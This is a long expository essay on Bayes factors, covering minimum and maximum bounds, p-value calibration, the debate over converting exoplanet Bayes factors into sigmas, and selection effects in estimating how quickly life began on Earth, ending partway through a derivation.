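A weighted average can't be smaller than the smallest number in it. So if the Bayes factor is at least k at every value of u, and both hypotheses give u the same prior, the marginal Bayes factor is at least k, whatever that prior is. The proof takes two lines:

P(D | u, H1) ≥ k × P(D | u, H0) for every u

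∫ P(D | u, H1) π(u) du ≥ k × ∫ P(D | u, H0) π(u) du

The first line is the assumption. To get the second, we multiply both sides by π(u), which is never negative, and integrate. Dividing by the integral on the right gives BF10 ≥ k. The same argument with the inequality reversed shows that an upper limit also holds after averaging.

For the strips, k is 10. The Bayes factor is 15 if the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the box was sensitive, and 10.1 if it thinks there is a 90% chance. No prior takes it below 10, so people who disagree about the boxes can still agree that the evidence is at least 10:1. The shared prior can even be improper if both integrals are finite, because its undefined constant cancels in the Bayes factor.

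*No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals* (2026) contains a similar proof about data a reader hasn't seen. If every data set the reader considers possible gives a Bayes factor between two limits, then the reader's own Bayes factor is also between those limits.

A minimum Bayes factor "for any u" covers only the values of u that the analyst considered. Suppose one box in a hundred is faulty, and its strips turn blue in any water. The Bayes factor for a faulty box is 1. If the other boxes are still evenly split, the marginal Bayes factor drops from 11 to 9.3. A 1% possibility has this much effect because strips from a faulty box always turn blue in clean water, which raises the faulty box's weight in the average to 17% when a strip turns blue.

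### When the hypotheses give the unknown different priors

Now suppose that most contaminated wells are in the countryside, where the local office has mostly dull strips, and most clean wells are in town, where the strips are mostly sensitive. If the well is contaminated, there is a 90% chance that the box was dull. If it is clean, there is a 90% chance that the box was sensitive. The chance of a blue strip is then 0.27 for a contaminated well and 0.082 for a clean one, so the Bayes factor is 3.3, even though it would still be 10 or 20, depending on the box, if we knew which box was used.

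The proof fails because there is no longer a single π to multiply by. With π1 and π0 for the two priors, the identity becomes

BF10 = ∫ BF(u) × [π1(u) / π0(u)] p(u | D, H0) du

which is a case of the general formula in *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide to reusing the results of gravitational-wave analyses. Nearly all the posterior weight under H0 is on the sensitive box, where π1/π0 is only 1/9.

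If nothing is known about the two priors, the only safe lower bound on the Bayes factor is the smallest numerator divided by the largest denominator. For the strips that is 0.20/0.09, or 2.2, which is well below 10. The Bayes factor would be this low if every contaminated well got a dull strip and every clean well got a sensitive one.

The safe bound can fall below 1. Suppose dull strips turn blue in only 6% of contaminated wells and 0.3% of clean ones. The Bayes factor for a dull strip is still 20, but the safe bound is 0.06/0.09. In the extreme case, a blue strip would favour a clean well by 3 to 2, even though a blue strip from either box, taken alone, favours contamination by at least 10 to 1.

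This is a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a treatment does better than its rival in every group of patients but worse overall. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) gives the exact condition for a reversal, which is impossible with equal weights but possible with unequal weights whenever the largest denominator exceeds the smallest numerator. Experimenters can make the weights nearly equal by randomising, here by shuffling the boxes before sending them out. In observational work, the weights depend on the process that produced the data, and the analyst has to argue that they are equal.

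A weaker bound holds when the two priors on u differ by a limited amount. If π1(u) is at least c × π0(u) at every u, one extra step in the two-line proof shows that BF10 is at least c × k. For example, if k is 13, BF10 stays above 10 as long as H1 gives every value of u at least 77% of the weight that H0 gives it.

### Selection effects

Equal priors can become unequal because of how the data reached the analyst. Suppose the boxes are shuffled, so sensitive and dull are equally likely for every well. The company then retests only the wells whose first strip stayed clear, using a second strip from the same box. One of these second strips turns blue.

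The clear first strip changes the probability that the box is dull, by an amount that depends on whether the well is contaminated. In a contaminated well, a sensitive strip would probably have turned blue, so the probability that the box is dull is 89%. In a clean well, almost any strip stays clear, so the probability is 52%. With these weights, the second strip has a Bayes factor of 5.7, although the factor would be 10 if we knew the box was sensitive and 20 if we knew it was dull.

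The contamination and the box were independent until the company selected on something that both affect. Brümmer and Swart state the general rule that observing a common effect makes its causes dependent. The same worry arises in the debate about life's early start, because whether anyone exists to ask the question may depend on both the lifespan of the biosphere and how quickly life begins.

One solution is to use the unequal priors and accept that the minimum is no longer a lower bound. The other is to count the selection as part of the data. The shared 50:50 prior then applies again, but the Bayes factor at each u must cover both strips, which makes it 1.1 for the sensitive box and 16 for the dull one. The theorem guarantees an overall Bayes factor of at least 1.1, and the actual value is 2.7. It would be a mistake to combine the shared prior with Bayes factors that ignore the selection.

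### Averages and worst cases in process tracing

When the hypotheses can't share a prior, a researcher can still report the worst case, as López and colleagues do with the second of their two Bayes factors for process tracing. In their example, nine of twelve observations are favourable. The researcher thinks elites brought an authoritarian leader to power, and the rival explanation is weak institutions.

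Their unknown, θ, is the proportion of all potential evidence, found or not, that favours the researcher's explanation. The researcher's hypothesis is that θ is above one half, and the rival hypothesis is that it is one half or less. These ranges don't overlap, so the hypotheses can't share a prior on θ and the theorem doesn't apply.

If all values of θ above one half are weighted equally, the probability of nine out of twelve under the researcher's hypothesis is 0.147. Weighting the rival's values equally gives 0.0071, so the Bayes factor is 20.7. But a critic may object that the rival's average includes values of θ near zero, where nine out of twelve is almost impossible. Putting all the rival's weight on θ at exactly one half raises the probability of the result to 0.054 and lowers the Bayes factor to 2.7, the smallest that any weighting of the rival's values can produce.

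This worst case applies only to the rival. For a fully safe bound, the critic would also choose the researcher's θ and would set it close to 1, where observations favouring the rival almost never occur. Even one such observation would then bring the bound close to zero.

There is no matching upper limit, because someone who puts most of the rival's weight near θ = 0 can make the Bayes factor as large as they like. The value 20.7 comes from one convention and is neither the top nor the middle of a range. If both hypotheses lean towards mixed evidence, with θ nearer one half, the Bayes factor is 7.4, and if both lean towards one-sided evidence, it is 28.

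Their rule requires a Bayes factor of at least 20 with equal weights, but only above 1 in the worst case. The worst-case condition means that no choice of weights for the rival hypothesis could make the observations favour it.

In small studies, however, the second condition adds almost nothing. When the equal-weights Bayes factor is exactly 20, the worst case is about 9.6 divided by the square root of the number of observations, so it stays above 1 until there are about 90 observations. López and colleagues tried their rule on six published studies, none of which had more than 17 observations. Two AI agents, one charitable and one sceptical, classified the evidence, and the researchers counted only the observations on which both agreed. Five studies passed. The sixth already failed the first condition, with an equal-weights Bayes factor of 4.2, but it passed once the researchers counted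 a particularly revealing letter as ten observations.

### Should researchers have to meet the threshold in the worst case?

A stricter rule would require the worst-case Bayes factor to reach 20. The best argument for this rule is that it limits the error rate. López and colleagues prove that if the rival is true, the worst-case Bayes factor reaches any threshold t at most one time in t, for every θ the rival allows. The equal-weights Bayes factor has this guarantee only on average over the rival's values. With twelve observations, it passes 20 whenever nine or more favour the researcher's hypothesis. If θ is exactly one half, that happens 7.3% of the time, which is above the 5% limit that the stricter rule guarantees.

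The worst case also suits arguments about case studies, because critics seldom state a prior. A researcher who reports it has already accounted for every weighting a critic might propose for the rival hypothesis.

But the stricter rule misses many true explanations. With twelve observations, the worst case is 9.4 for ten in favour and 52 for eleven, so a researcher would need eleven. If three quarters of the available evidence favours the researcher's explanation, the chance of getting eleven or more is 16%, compared with 65% for nine or more. Of the six published studies, only two reach 20 in the worst case without extra weight for the letter.

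The worst case may also describe the rival hypothesis poorly. Someone who thinks weak institutions explain the leader's rise would probably expect most of the evidence to point to institutions, not exactly half. Assuming the worst case therefore gives the critic the benefit of a hypothesis that few people hold.

The worst case still takes the classification of each observation as given and assumes that the search was unbiased and the observations independent. If the search was 1% more likely to find an observation favoring the researcher's hypothesis than one favoring the rival's, the equal-weights Bayes factor drops from 20.7 to 20. A correlation of 0.02 between every pair of observations reduces it to 13.8, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces it to 2.2. Case studies often use several documents from one source, so dependence of this size is quite plausible, and it seems a more serious threat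 than an awkward choice of weights.

Brümmer and Swart make a more general case for averaging. A court deciding whether a voice on a recording belongs to the defendant needs one Bayes factor to combine with its prior odds. If an expert instead reports a range of ratios, one for each plausible value of the unknowns, the court has no rule for using it. Their experiments measured how often decisions were wrong. When the calibration data came from only three speakers, averaging over the unknowns clearly beat plugging in a single best estimate, which produced overconfident ratios. The gap narrowed with ten speakers.

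The minimum Bayes factor avoids part of this objection because it is sometimes enough to make a decision. If a decision needs a Bayes factor of 10 and the minimum is 13, the average must be at least 13, so nobody has to calculate it. If the minimum is 2.7, the decision remains open, and someone has to defend a particular set of weights.

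## Upper bounds on the Bayes factor from p-values

A minimum Bayes factor of 13 is enough to call evidence strong, whatever prior a reader holds. A maximum can only rule out strong evidence. If no reasonable prior takes the Bayes factor above 2.5, people can agree that the evidence isn't strong without agreeing on a prior. But if the maximum is 23, the actual Bayes factor could be 18, 2 or 0.1, so the evidence may or may not be strong.

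A p-value depends only on the null hypothesis, whereas a Bayes factor also needs an alternative, so no formula converts one into the other. But one can find the largest Bayes factor that any alternative could give, and statisticians use this maximum to interpret p-values.

### The best-fitting alternative

The simplest limit follows from the fact that a marginal likelihood is an average. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the alternative does best if it put all its weight, in advance, on exactly the effect that the data then showed. Suppose the estimate is z standard errors from zero and its error follows a bell curve. At the observed value, the null's curve has a height proportional to exp(−z²/2), and a curve centred on the observed value has a height proportional to 1. Therefore

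BF10 ≤ exp(z²/2)

A two-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z of 1.96, which limits the Bayes factor to 6.8. A Bayes factor of 10 needs a z of at least √(2 ln 10), or about 2.15, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.032. A result with a p-value of 0.04 is therefore significant by the usual standard, but no prior can make it strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale.

Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage explained this limit to psychologists in 1963. They suggested taking z from a one-sided test, because the best-fitting effect always lies on one side of zero. A one-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z of 1.64, so the limit drops to 3.9, and it reaches 10 only when the p-value falls to about 0.016.

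Even the smaller figure overstates the evidence for the alternative. Nobody planning the study could have known the exact estimate beforehand, and choosing a hypothesis afterwards to match it uses the data twice.

### A limit from the p-value alone

Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, found a stricter limit by treating the p-value itself as the data. If the null is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so its probability density is 1 everywhere. If there is a real effect, small p-values are more common. They described this with a family of curves:

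f(p) = ζ p^(ζ−1), with ζ between 0 and 1

When ζ is 1, the density is the null's flat curve, and smaller values of ζ put more of the p-values near zero. The null's density is 1, so f(p) is the Bayes factor for that alternative over the null.

The next step is to find the ζ that makes f(p) as large as possible. The logarithm of f(p) is ln ζ + (ζ − 1) ln p. Its slope with respect to ζ is 1/ζ + ln p, which is zero when ζ = 1/ln(1/p). At that value p^ζ equals 1/e, and substituting it into f(p) gives

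BF10 ≤ 1/(−e p ln p)

This holds when p is below 1/e, or about 0.37. For larger p-values, the flat curve gives the largest Bayes factor, and the limit is 1. No single ζ gives a Bayes factor above the limit, so no average over values of ζ does either, and the limit holds for every prior on ζ. In a later report, *On the Interpretation of P-Values*, Sellke (2017) notes that an equivalent formula had appeared in a 1993 paper by Vovk.

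At p = 0.05, the Bayes factor against the null is at most 2.5, which it reaches when ζ = 0.33. A Bayes factor of 10 requires a p-value of about 0.0075 or lower. With even prior odds, the null therefore has a probability of at least 29% at p = 0.05 and at least 11% at p = 0.01.

Sellke and colleagues simulated a series of drug trials in which half the drugs do nothing. Whatever the effects of the working drugs, at least 23% of the trials with a p-value close to 0.05 tested a useless drug, and the typical figure was closer to 50%. For p-values close to 0.01, the minimum was 7% and the typical figure about 15%.

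A useless drug gives a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 in 1% of trials. A drug whose true effect is two standard errors does so in 3.7% of trials, which is about the highest rate possible for any drug. The rate is close to 1% if the true effect is half a standard error, and about 0.5% if it is four standard errors, because an effect that large usually gives a much smaller p-value. A p-value of 0.045 is therefore mild evidence for no effect over an effect of four standard errors.

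These figures apply to a p-value close to 0.05. Among all trials with p-values below 0.05, the share of useless drugs could be as low as 4.8%, because that group includes trials with p-values of 0.001 or less. A reader who knows that a trial's p-value was 0.049 has no reason to group it with those trials.

### How the choice of priors changes the limit

Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, had already derived the largest Bayes factor for several classes of prior on the effect size. The table lists their upper bounds beside the other two.

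| Priors allowed for the effect | Limit at p = 0.05 | Limit at p = 0.01 | Limit at p = 0.001 | p-value needed for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any prior: exp(z²/2) | 6.8 | 28 | 225 | 0.032 |
| Symmetric about zero | 3.4 | 14 | 113 | 0.014 |
| Symmetric, with a single peak at zero | 2.4 | 8.2 | 55 | 0.0077 |
| 1/(−e p ln p) | 2.5 | 8.0 | 53 | 0.0075 |
| Bell curves centred on zero | 2.1 | 6.5 | 42 | 0.0057 |

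Requiring the prior to be symmetric around zero halves the limit, because half its weight must go on effects in the wrong direction. Also requiring a single peak at zero lowers the limit further, because such a prior can't give more weight to an effect of the observed size than to a smaller one. It therefore has to put some weight on effects close to zero, under which the data are hardly more probable than under the null.

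The formula 1/(−e p ln p) stays close to the limit for single-peaked priors, although its derivation doesn't use effect sizes. The derivation instead requires a condition on the p-values that the alternative predicts. Among p-values below a given level, the proportion that are also below half that level must never fall as the level shrinks.

For example, a bell-curve prior 2.73 standard errors wide gives studies an average 50% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level. Under this prior, the proportion of p-values in the lower half of their range rises from 82% for all p-values to 88% for those below 0.05 and 90% for those below 0.001, so the condition holds. If the alternative fixes the effect at two standard errors, the proportion falls from 91% to 78% to 70%, so the condition fails. This is why the formula's limit of 2.5 at p = 0.05 doesn't apply to the alternatives that produce the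 6.8.

In *What's the evidence?*, Held (2017) gives an expression for the largest Bayes factor when a test covers d parameters and uses a standard type of normal prior. With d = 1 it gives the last row of the table, and with d = 2 it gives exactly 1/(−e p ln p). As d becomes very large, it approaches exp(z²/2) with the one-sided z.

Sellke and colleagues note that many statisticians think the symmetric, single-peaked priors include every sensible objective choice. That seems right for a study that begins without evidence about the effect. But scientists often run a study because a pilot experiment suggested an effect, a possibility Sellke also raises. If researchers drop unpromising ideas early, the effects that reach a full experiment may cluster a standard error or two from zero, and the Bayes factor could then exceed the bound his formula gives.

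The formula also fails in small samples. Researchers use a t-test when the spread of the data is unknown. For that test, Sellke found that with bell-curve priors the formula holds if there are at least 10 degrees of freedom (roughly 11 observations) at p = 0.05, or at least 19 at p = 0.001. With only four observations and a p-value of 0.001, the Bayes factor can reach 140, while the formula gives 53.

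These limits don't depend on the sample size, although the actual Bayes factor does. For the wax measurement, which was three standard errors from zero, the limits are 90 for any prior and 23 from the p-value formula. With a 1 °C prior, the actual Bayes factor was 8.6 for 100 measurements and 0.09 for a million.

Sellke suggests estimating a typical Bayes factor as three quarters of the formula's upper limit. This estimate is reasonable for p-values between 0.001 and 0.05 if the studies are sensitive enough that a real effect gives a median p-value between 0.01 and 0.05. It gives a Bayes factor of about 1.8 for a p-value of 0.05 and about 6 for a p-value of 0.01.

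### The proposal to lower the significance threshold to 0.005

The limits became part of a public campaign when *Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017) proposed lowering the usual p-value threshold for claims of new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. Results between the two thresholds would be called "suggestive". The proposal excluded fields that already had stricter rules, such as particle physics, and did not address replications. The paper had 72 authors, including Sellke, and appeared in print in January 2018.

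In arguing that the old threshold was weak, Benjamin and colleagues calculated that a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor between about 2.5 and 3.4 under reasonable assumptions, which they thought was lower than many scientists would guess. They also cited estimates that the prior odds of a real effect in psychology experiments may be only about 1:10. With those odds, a p-value of 0.05 would leave the null favoured by at least about 3 to 1.

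*Redefine statistical significance* gives Bayes factors of 14 to 26 for the new threshold of p = 0.005. The lower figure is 1/(−e p ln p). The higher one, 25.7, comes from an alternative that puts half its weight 2.81 standard errors above zero and half 2.81 below, the same distance from zero as a result with p = 0.005. That alternative came from *Revised standards for statistical evidence* (Johnson, 2013), in which Valen Johnson, one of the 72 coauthors of the later paper, matched ordinary significance tests with Bayesian tests that reject the null for the same data.

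The limits support the first half of this argument much better than the second. At p = 0.05, the Bayes factor is below 10 for any prior, so the evidence can't be strong. At p = 0.005, the figures of 14 and 26 are each the most that a class of priors can give, and a maximum above 10 doesn't show that the evidence is strong. Normal priors give a Bayes factor of at most 11 at this p-value, and it falls to 4.9 if the prior is 10 standard errors wide and to 0.5 if it is 100 wide. Sellke's three-quarters rule gives 10.4. So 0.005 is about where evidence becomes strong on Jeffreys's scale for well-designed studies of moderate size, but large studies with wide priors would need a smaller p-value.

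*Why significance testers should reject the argument to redefine statistical significance* (2017) objects that the argument appeals to people who want a p-value of 0.05 to mean roughly a 5% probability that the null is true, which misreads the p-value. The figures also apply only to two-sided tests of an exact null, such as no effect.

Benjamin and colleagues' other argument concerns the share of significant results that are false positives, and doesn't use these bounds. That share depends on what proportion of the tested nulls are true. If there is one real effect for every ten true nulls, and tests detect every real effect, a third of significant results are false positives at a threshold of 0.05 and about 5% at 0.005. With one real effect for every 40 true nulls, 17% are false positives even at 0.005.

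Replication projects gave some support for lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. In psychology, 50% of original findings with p-values below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics the figures were 85% and 44%, though from only 16 studies. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the lower threshold takes about 70% more participants.

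### Turning Bayes factors into sigmas

Astronomers used the same formula in reverse, to convert Bayes factors into p-values. Researchers who look for gases in the atmospheres of distant planets usually fit one model with the gas and one without, and calculate a Bayes factor. Many of them set the Bayes factor equal to 1/(−e p ln p), solved for p, and converted the result to sigmas, which astronomers often use to report p-values. A p-value of 0.046 is 2 sigma, and 0.0027 is 3 sigma.

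*Exoplaneteers Keep Overestimating Sigma Significances* (Kipping and Benneke, 2025) traces how astronomers came to invert the formula to convert Bayes factors into sigmas. Roberto Trotta's 2008 review introduced the formula to astronomers without inverting it. Benneke and Sara Seager inverted it in 2013 to give colleagues who had never used Bayes factors a sense of scale. The conversion then became routine, and some later papers cited only Benneke and Seager for it or gave no source.

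The best-known case is K2-18 b, a planet that orbits a small red star. In 2025 Nikku Madhusudhan and colleagues reported evidence that its atmosphere contains dimethyl sulfide or the related dimethyl disulfide. On Earth, dimethyl sulfide comes mainly from living things. Their Bayes factors ranged from 17.5 to 68, and the abstract gave the significance as 3 sigma. Kipping and Benneke confirmed that the published sigmas are exactly what the inverted formula gives, which is 2.9 sigma for 17.5 and 3.4 sigma for 68.

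The University of Cambridge's press release went further and explained three sigma as a 0.3% probability that the observations "occurred by chance". This would be a mistake even for a real p-value, which is calculated by assuming that the null is true. With even prior odds, the model without these gases has a probability of 5.4% for a Bayes factor of 17.5 and 1.4% for a Bayes factor of 68. If the prior odds that either gas is present were 1:100, a Bayes factor of 17.5 would raise the probability to only 15%.

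### Which way the inequality runs

Kipping and Benneke say that the inverted formula gives the maximum number of sigmas a result could have. They argue that a Bayes factor of 21 therefore corresponds to "at most" 3 sigma, and that the K2-18 b abstract should have said "less than" 3 sigma. Thorngren and colleagues reply that the formula gives the minimum.

Suppose that the formula applies and that the Bayes factor is 21. Then

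21 ≤ 1/(−e p ln p)

Both 21 and −p ln p are positive, so rearranging gives

−p ln p ≤ 1/(21e) = 0.0175

A Bayes factor of 21 requires −p ln p to be at most 0.0175. This quantity increases with p for p between 0 and 0.37. It is 0.0174 at p = 0.003 and 0.0221 at p = 0.004, so p can be no larger than 0.0030. A smaller p-value means more sigmas, so a Bayes factor of 21 corresponds to at least 3.0 sigma, and Thorngren and colleagues are right about the direction of the bound.

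Kipping and Benneke reach the opposite answer by treating 21 as an upper bound on the Bayes factor. They write that the true value could be lower, say 15, and inverting 15 gives a p-value of 0.0045, or 2.8 sigma. But the astronomers had calculated the Bayes factor, so 21 is its actual value, and a p-value of 0.0045 allows a Bayes factor of at most 15. Their reading is correct for someone who starts from a p-value of 0.0030, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of at most 21.

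The wax example provides a numerical check because it meets the formula's condition and its p-value is known. The measurement was 3 sigma from zero, and the Bayes factor with the 1 °C prior was 8.6. Inverting the formula for a Bayes factor of 8.6 gives 2.6 sigma, which is below the actual 3 sigma, as expected from the algebra. Benneke and Seager wrote in 2013 that a Bayes factor of 21 means "at least" 3 sigma. Kipping and Benneke call "at least" a typographical error, but it was correct if the formula applied.

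### Whether the formula applies at all

Thorngren and colleagues think that the bound doesn't apply here, so a p-value calculated from a Bayes factor can't safely be reported as either "at least" or "at most" that value. Sellke and colleagues started with a p-value from a defined test of a null hypothesis with no unknown parameters, but a model of a planet's atmosphere without sulfur gases still has unknown temperatures, clouds and abundances. A p-value also belongs to a particular test, and an astronomer who starts from a Bayes factor hasn't chosen one. Sellke and colleagues recommended other methods, including Bayes factors, whenever a specific alternative is available.

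As a counterexample, Thorngren and colleagues used their made-up data with a slope and a sine wave. The Bayes factor for the slope was 2,465 with their original priors (it depends heavily on those priors). Inverting the formula gives a p-value of 0.000013, or 4.4 sigma, so a valid test should give a p-value no larger than that. They tried four ways of testing for a slope:

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
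| Ordinary correlation | 0.0211 |
| Kendall's rank correlation | 0.032 |
| Correlation compared with data simulated from the prior | 0.0318 |
| Correlation compared with data simulated from the posterior | 0.000016 |

All four exceed the supposed maximum, three of them by a factor of more than 1,000, so the inverted formula does not limit the p-value of an arbitrary test.

Thorngren and colleagues' example is weaker evidence that the formula exaggerates sigmas. They acknowledge that the two ordinary correlation tests are insensitive because they ignore the sine wave. The fourth test misses the limit only narrowly. They didn't report the most natural comparison, a test of the slope that fits the sine wave in both models, but a rough calculation suggests that it would fall within the limit. The true slope was 0.15, and a Bayes factor of 2,465 requires an estimate about four or more standard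 errors from zero, so the standard error was probably no more than about 0.04. With a prior of width 2, the penalty for the extra parameter is then around 50, so the data are more than 100,000 times as likely under the best-fitting slope as under a slope of zero. The p-value would be a few in a million.

Their reanalysis of a real planet supports the same conclusion. They fitted the spectrum of WASP-39 b, a hot gas giant, with and without sulfur dioxide and found a Bayes factor of 221 for the gas, which the inverted formula converts to 3.7 sigma. Adding the gas improved the fit by 20.1 on the chi-squared scale and added three parameters. The standard test for such an improvement gives a p-value of about 0.00016, or 3.8 sigma. That test is only approximate here because two of the three parameters have no meaning without the gas and the models fit the spectrum poorly overall.

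The inverted formula is more clearly misleading as a guide to confidence. With even prior odds, a Bayes factor of 221 means the model without sulfur dioxide has a probability of about 0.45%, over 20 times the p-value from the inversion. For the dimethyl sulfide claim, Thorngren and colleagues replace 3 sigma with a null probability of 4.2%, compared with 0.3% in the press release. Readers who treat sigmas as a measure of confidence will therefore be overconfident, even where the conversion to a p-value is roughly right.

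Thorngren and colleagues found the conversion in nearly every study of exoplanet atmospheres that used Bayes factors. Many detections, such as carbon dioxide on WASP-39 b, remain strong without it. The conversion most affected results reported at 2 to 3.5 sigma. Thorngren's team worries most about planning, because astronomers often justify telescope time by simulating how long it would take to reach 3 sigma. If that target really means odds of 23 to 1, the observations may be too short to be conclusive.

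### Other conversions

Kipping and Benneke compare five ways of turning a Bayes factor B into sigmas. The table applies them to three values.

| Conversion | B = 3 | B = 21 | B = 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert 1/(−e p ln p) | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| √(2 ln B), from Kass and Raftery | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Treat 1/(B + 1) as the p-value | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Invert 1/(−e p ln p), then subtract one sigma | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
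| Treat 2/(B + 1) as the p-value | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The second row is the limit exp(z²/2) solved for z. In a simple test like the one on the wax, a Bayes factor of 21 therefore means at least 2.5 sigma under any prior, and at least 3.0 if the prior also meets the condition behind the p-value formula. The third row treats the null's posterior probability as a p-value, so a Bayes factor of 1, which is no evidence, comes out as 0.7 sigma. The last row fixes this by doubling the probability.

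Converting a Bayes factor of 21 to sigma can thus give a value from 1.7 to 3.0, and Kipping and Benneke conclude that astronomers should stop converting and report the Bayes factor itself. Thorngren and colleagues also want astronomers to report the odds or the model's probability, along with measures that depend less on the prior.

Thorngren and colleagues doubt that astronomers would call odds of 15 to 1 strong, although Jeffreys did. They suggest rough Bayes factor targets of 10 for an "indication", 21 for a minor result and 369 for a detection. A Bayes factor of 369 leaves the null a probability of 0.27%, which equals the p-value for 3 sigma. The Bayes factors for K2-18 b, from 17.5 to 68, fall well short of that.

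## A minimum odds ratio from the early start of life

Earth had liquid water by about 4.4 billion years ago (4.4 Gya), and the first traces of life appear within a few hundred million years of that. Many scientists take this as a sign that abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, is fast wherever conditions resemble those of the early Earth. Kipping's odds of 13:1 quantify this idea. The main obstacle to this inference is that if life had started much later on Earth, observers might not have evolved in time to notice.

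### The selection effect

Suppose that evolution always needs about 3.7 billion years to turn the first organisms into scientists, and that Earth will support plants and animals for only another 0.9 billion years. For scientists ever to appear here, life had to begin before 2.8 billion years ago (Gya). Kipping uses this example to show that a start at 3.7 Gya, the date of some early fossils, would be unremarkable, because it falls near the middle of the period from 4.4 to 2.8 Gya in which life could have begun and still led to us.

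The effect can be large even if evolution takes no fixed amount of time. Suppose a million planets each stay habitable for 5 Gyr. Life takes 100 Gyr on average to start, and observers take another 100 Gyr on average to evolve, so both events are rare. Life begins within the first 0.2 Gyr on about 2,000 planets, or 0.2% of them. About 1,200 planets produce observers while still habitable, and life began within the first 0.2 Gyr on about 95 of those, or 8%. An early start is 40 times as common on planets that produce observers as on planets in general.

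In a universe where life always starts at once, every planet with observers has an early start, compared with 8% of such planets in the previous universe. An early start therefore favours quick life by about 13 to 1. A scientist who forgot about the selection effect would put the odds at 500 to 1.

The physicist Brandon Carter raised this problem in 1983. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* that he started from a coincidence. Intelligent life took about 4 Gyr to appear on Earth, close to the whole time the Sun allows, although the physics of stars has nothing to do with the pace of evolution. Carter's explanation was that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. Most planets never produce it, and the few that do must produce it within the star's lifetime, often late.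 In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter calls an evolutionary step hard if it would happen given unlimited time but is improbable in the time available. The early-start debate is partly about whether abiogenesis was a hard step.

### Spiegel and Turner's model

Spiegel and Turner treated abiogenesis as a random event that happens at a constant average rate λ once a planet becomes habitable (*Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, 2011). The chance that life begins within a time t after that is 1 − e^(−λt).

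Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, derive the correction for the selection effect step by step. If λ is 0.01 per Gyr, nearly all the random start times come out later than 4.5 Gyr, which is incompatible with anyone being here. The remedy is to discard every start time later than some limit t2, the latest at which life could have begun and still led to observers by now, and to rescale the rest so that their probabilities add up to one. If t1 is the time by which we know that life existed, the probability of the data is

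P(D | λ) = (1 − e^(−λ t1)) / (1 − e^(−λ t2))

The probability of an early start, given that observers exist, is close to 1 if the rate at which life starts is very high. If the rate is very low, the probability levels off at t1/t2, because a single rare event is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period that allows observers. Since it never drops to zero, even a very early start cannot rule out a tiny rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues proved the same result for a chain of several unlikely steps.

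Dividing the first limit by the second gives a Bayes factor of t2/t1 for fast over slow abiogenesis. Spiegel and Turner tried several sets of dates:

- In the "optimistic" case, life appeared within 0.2 Gyr and could have waited until 3 Gyr, which gives 15.
- In the conservative cases, life appeared within 0.8 Gyr and had at most 0.9 Gyr, which gives 1.1.
- In a purely hypothetical case, life appeared within 0.01 Gyr, which gives 300.

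They followed Jeffreys in treating a Bayes factor of 10 as the threshold for a strong reason to prefer one model, so they considered 15 borderline and only 300 decisive.

The Bayes factor of 15 compares two extreme rates. Estimating how probable any particular rate is requires a prior over all the rates in between, and Spiegel and Turner found that the result depended mostly on that prior. The table shows the probability that λ is below 1 per Gyr, meaning that life would typically take more than a billion years to start. It uses their optimistic dates and rates from 0.001 to 1,000 per Gyr (from 0 to 1,000 for the first prior).

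| Prior | Before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| All orders of magnitude equally likely | 50% | about 10% |
| All average waiting times equally likely | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The first and third priors decide the question in advance, though they look neutral. According to Spiegel and Turner, an earlier analysis by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis, which had found strong support for common life, in effect used the first prior without stating it. Spiegel and Turner preferred the middle prior because it lets the data affect the answer, but that answer also depends on the lowest rate allowed. If the range extends down to 10^−22 per Gyr, roughly one origin of life in the observable universe, the 10% becomes nearly 40%.

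They concluded that the early start is encouraging but consistent with life being extremely rare. They thought a second, independent origin of life, for example on Mars, would be much better evidence, because our existence didn't require one.

### Two random events in one window

Spiegel and Turner had to pick a value for how long evolution takes, and t2 depends on it. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping treated this time as unknown too. His model has two random events, the origin of life and then the appearance of observers. Each has its own constant rate, and both must happen within the period T for which Earth stays habitable for creatures like us.

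He starts this period 4.404 Gya, the age of zircon crystals that show liquid water was present. He ends it 0.9 Gyr from now, when a 1992 estimate by Ken Caldeira and James Kasting has plants dying out, which would end the food chain and the oxygen supply. Microbes might survive much longer, but T is the time available for observers to evolve, so they don't count. This gives T = 5.304 Gyr.

Kipping avoided Spiegel and Turner's trouble with priors by comparing only extreme rates. "Fast" abiogenesis means that life starts almost as soon as it can, and "slow" means that it is so rare that even one start within the window is lucky. The probability of the data levels off to a definite value at each extreme, so no prior over the rate of abiogenesis is necessary. He defended ignoring the rates in between by arguing that life probably arises on nearly all Earth-like planets or on hardly any, since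 it would take a fine-tuned rate for life to arise on about half of them.

### Deriving the formula from areas

The formula needs only two dates and T:

- tL is the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life.
- tI is the time from that evidence to the first observers, whom Kipping takes to be modern humans, so tL + tI = 4.404 Gyr.

The true dates are less certain, because life began some time before it left evidence. Let x be the true starting time and y the true time from then until observers appeared. Since x + y has to be less than T, every possible history is a point on a graph of y against x, inside a right-angled triangle with two sides of length T and an area of T²/2.

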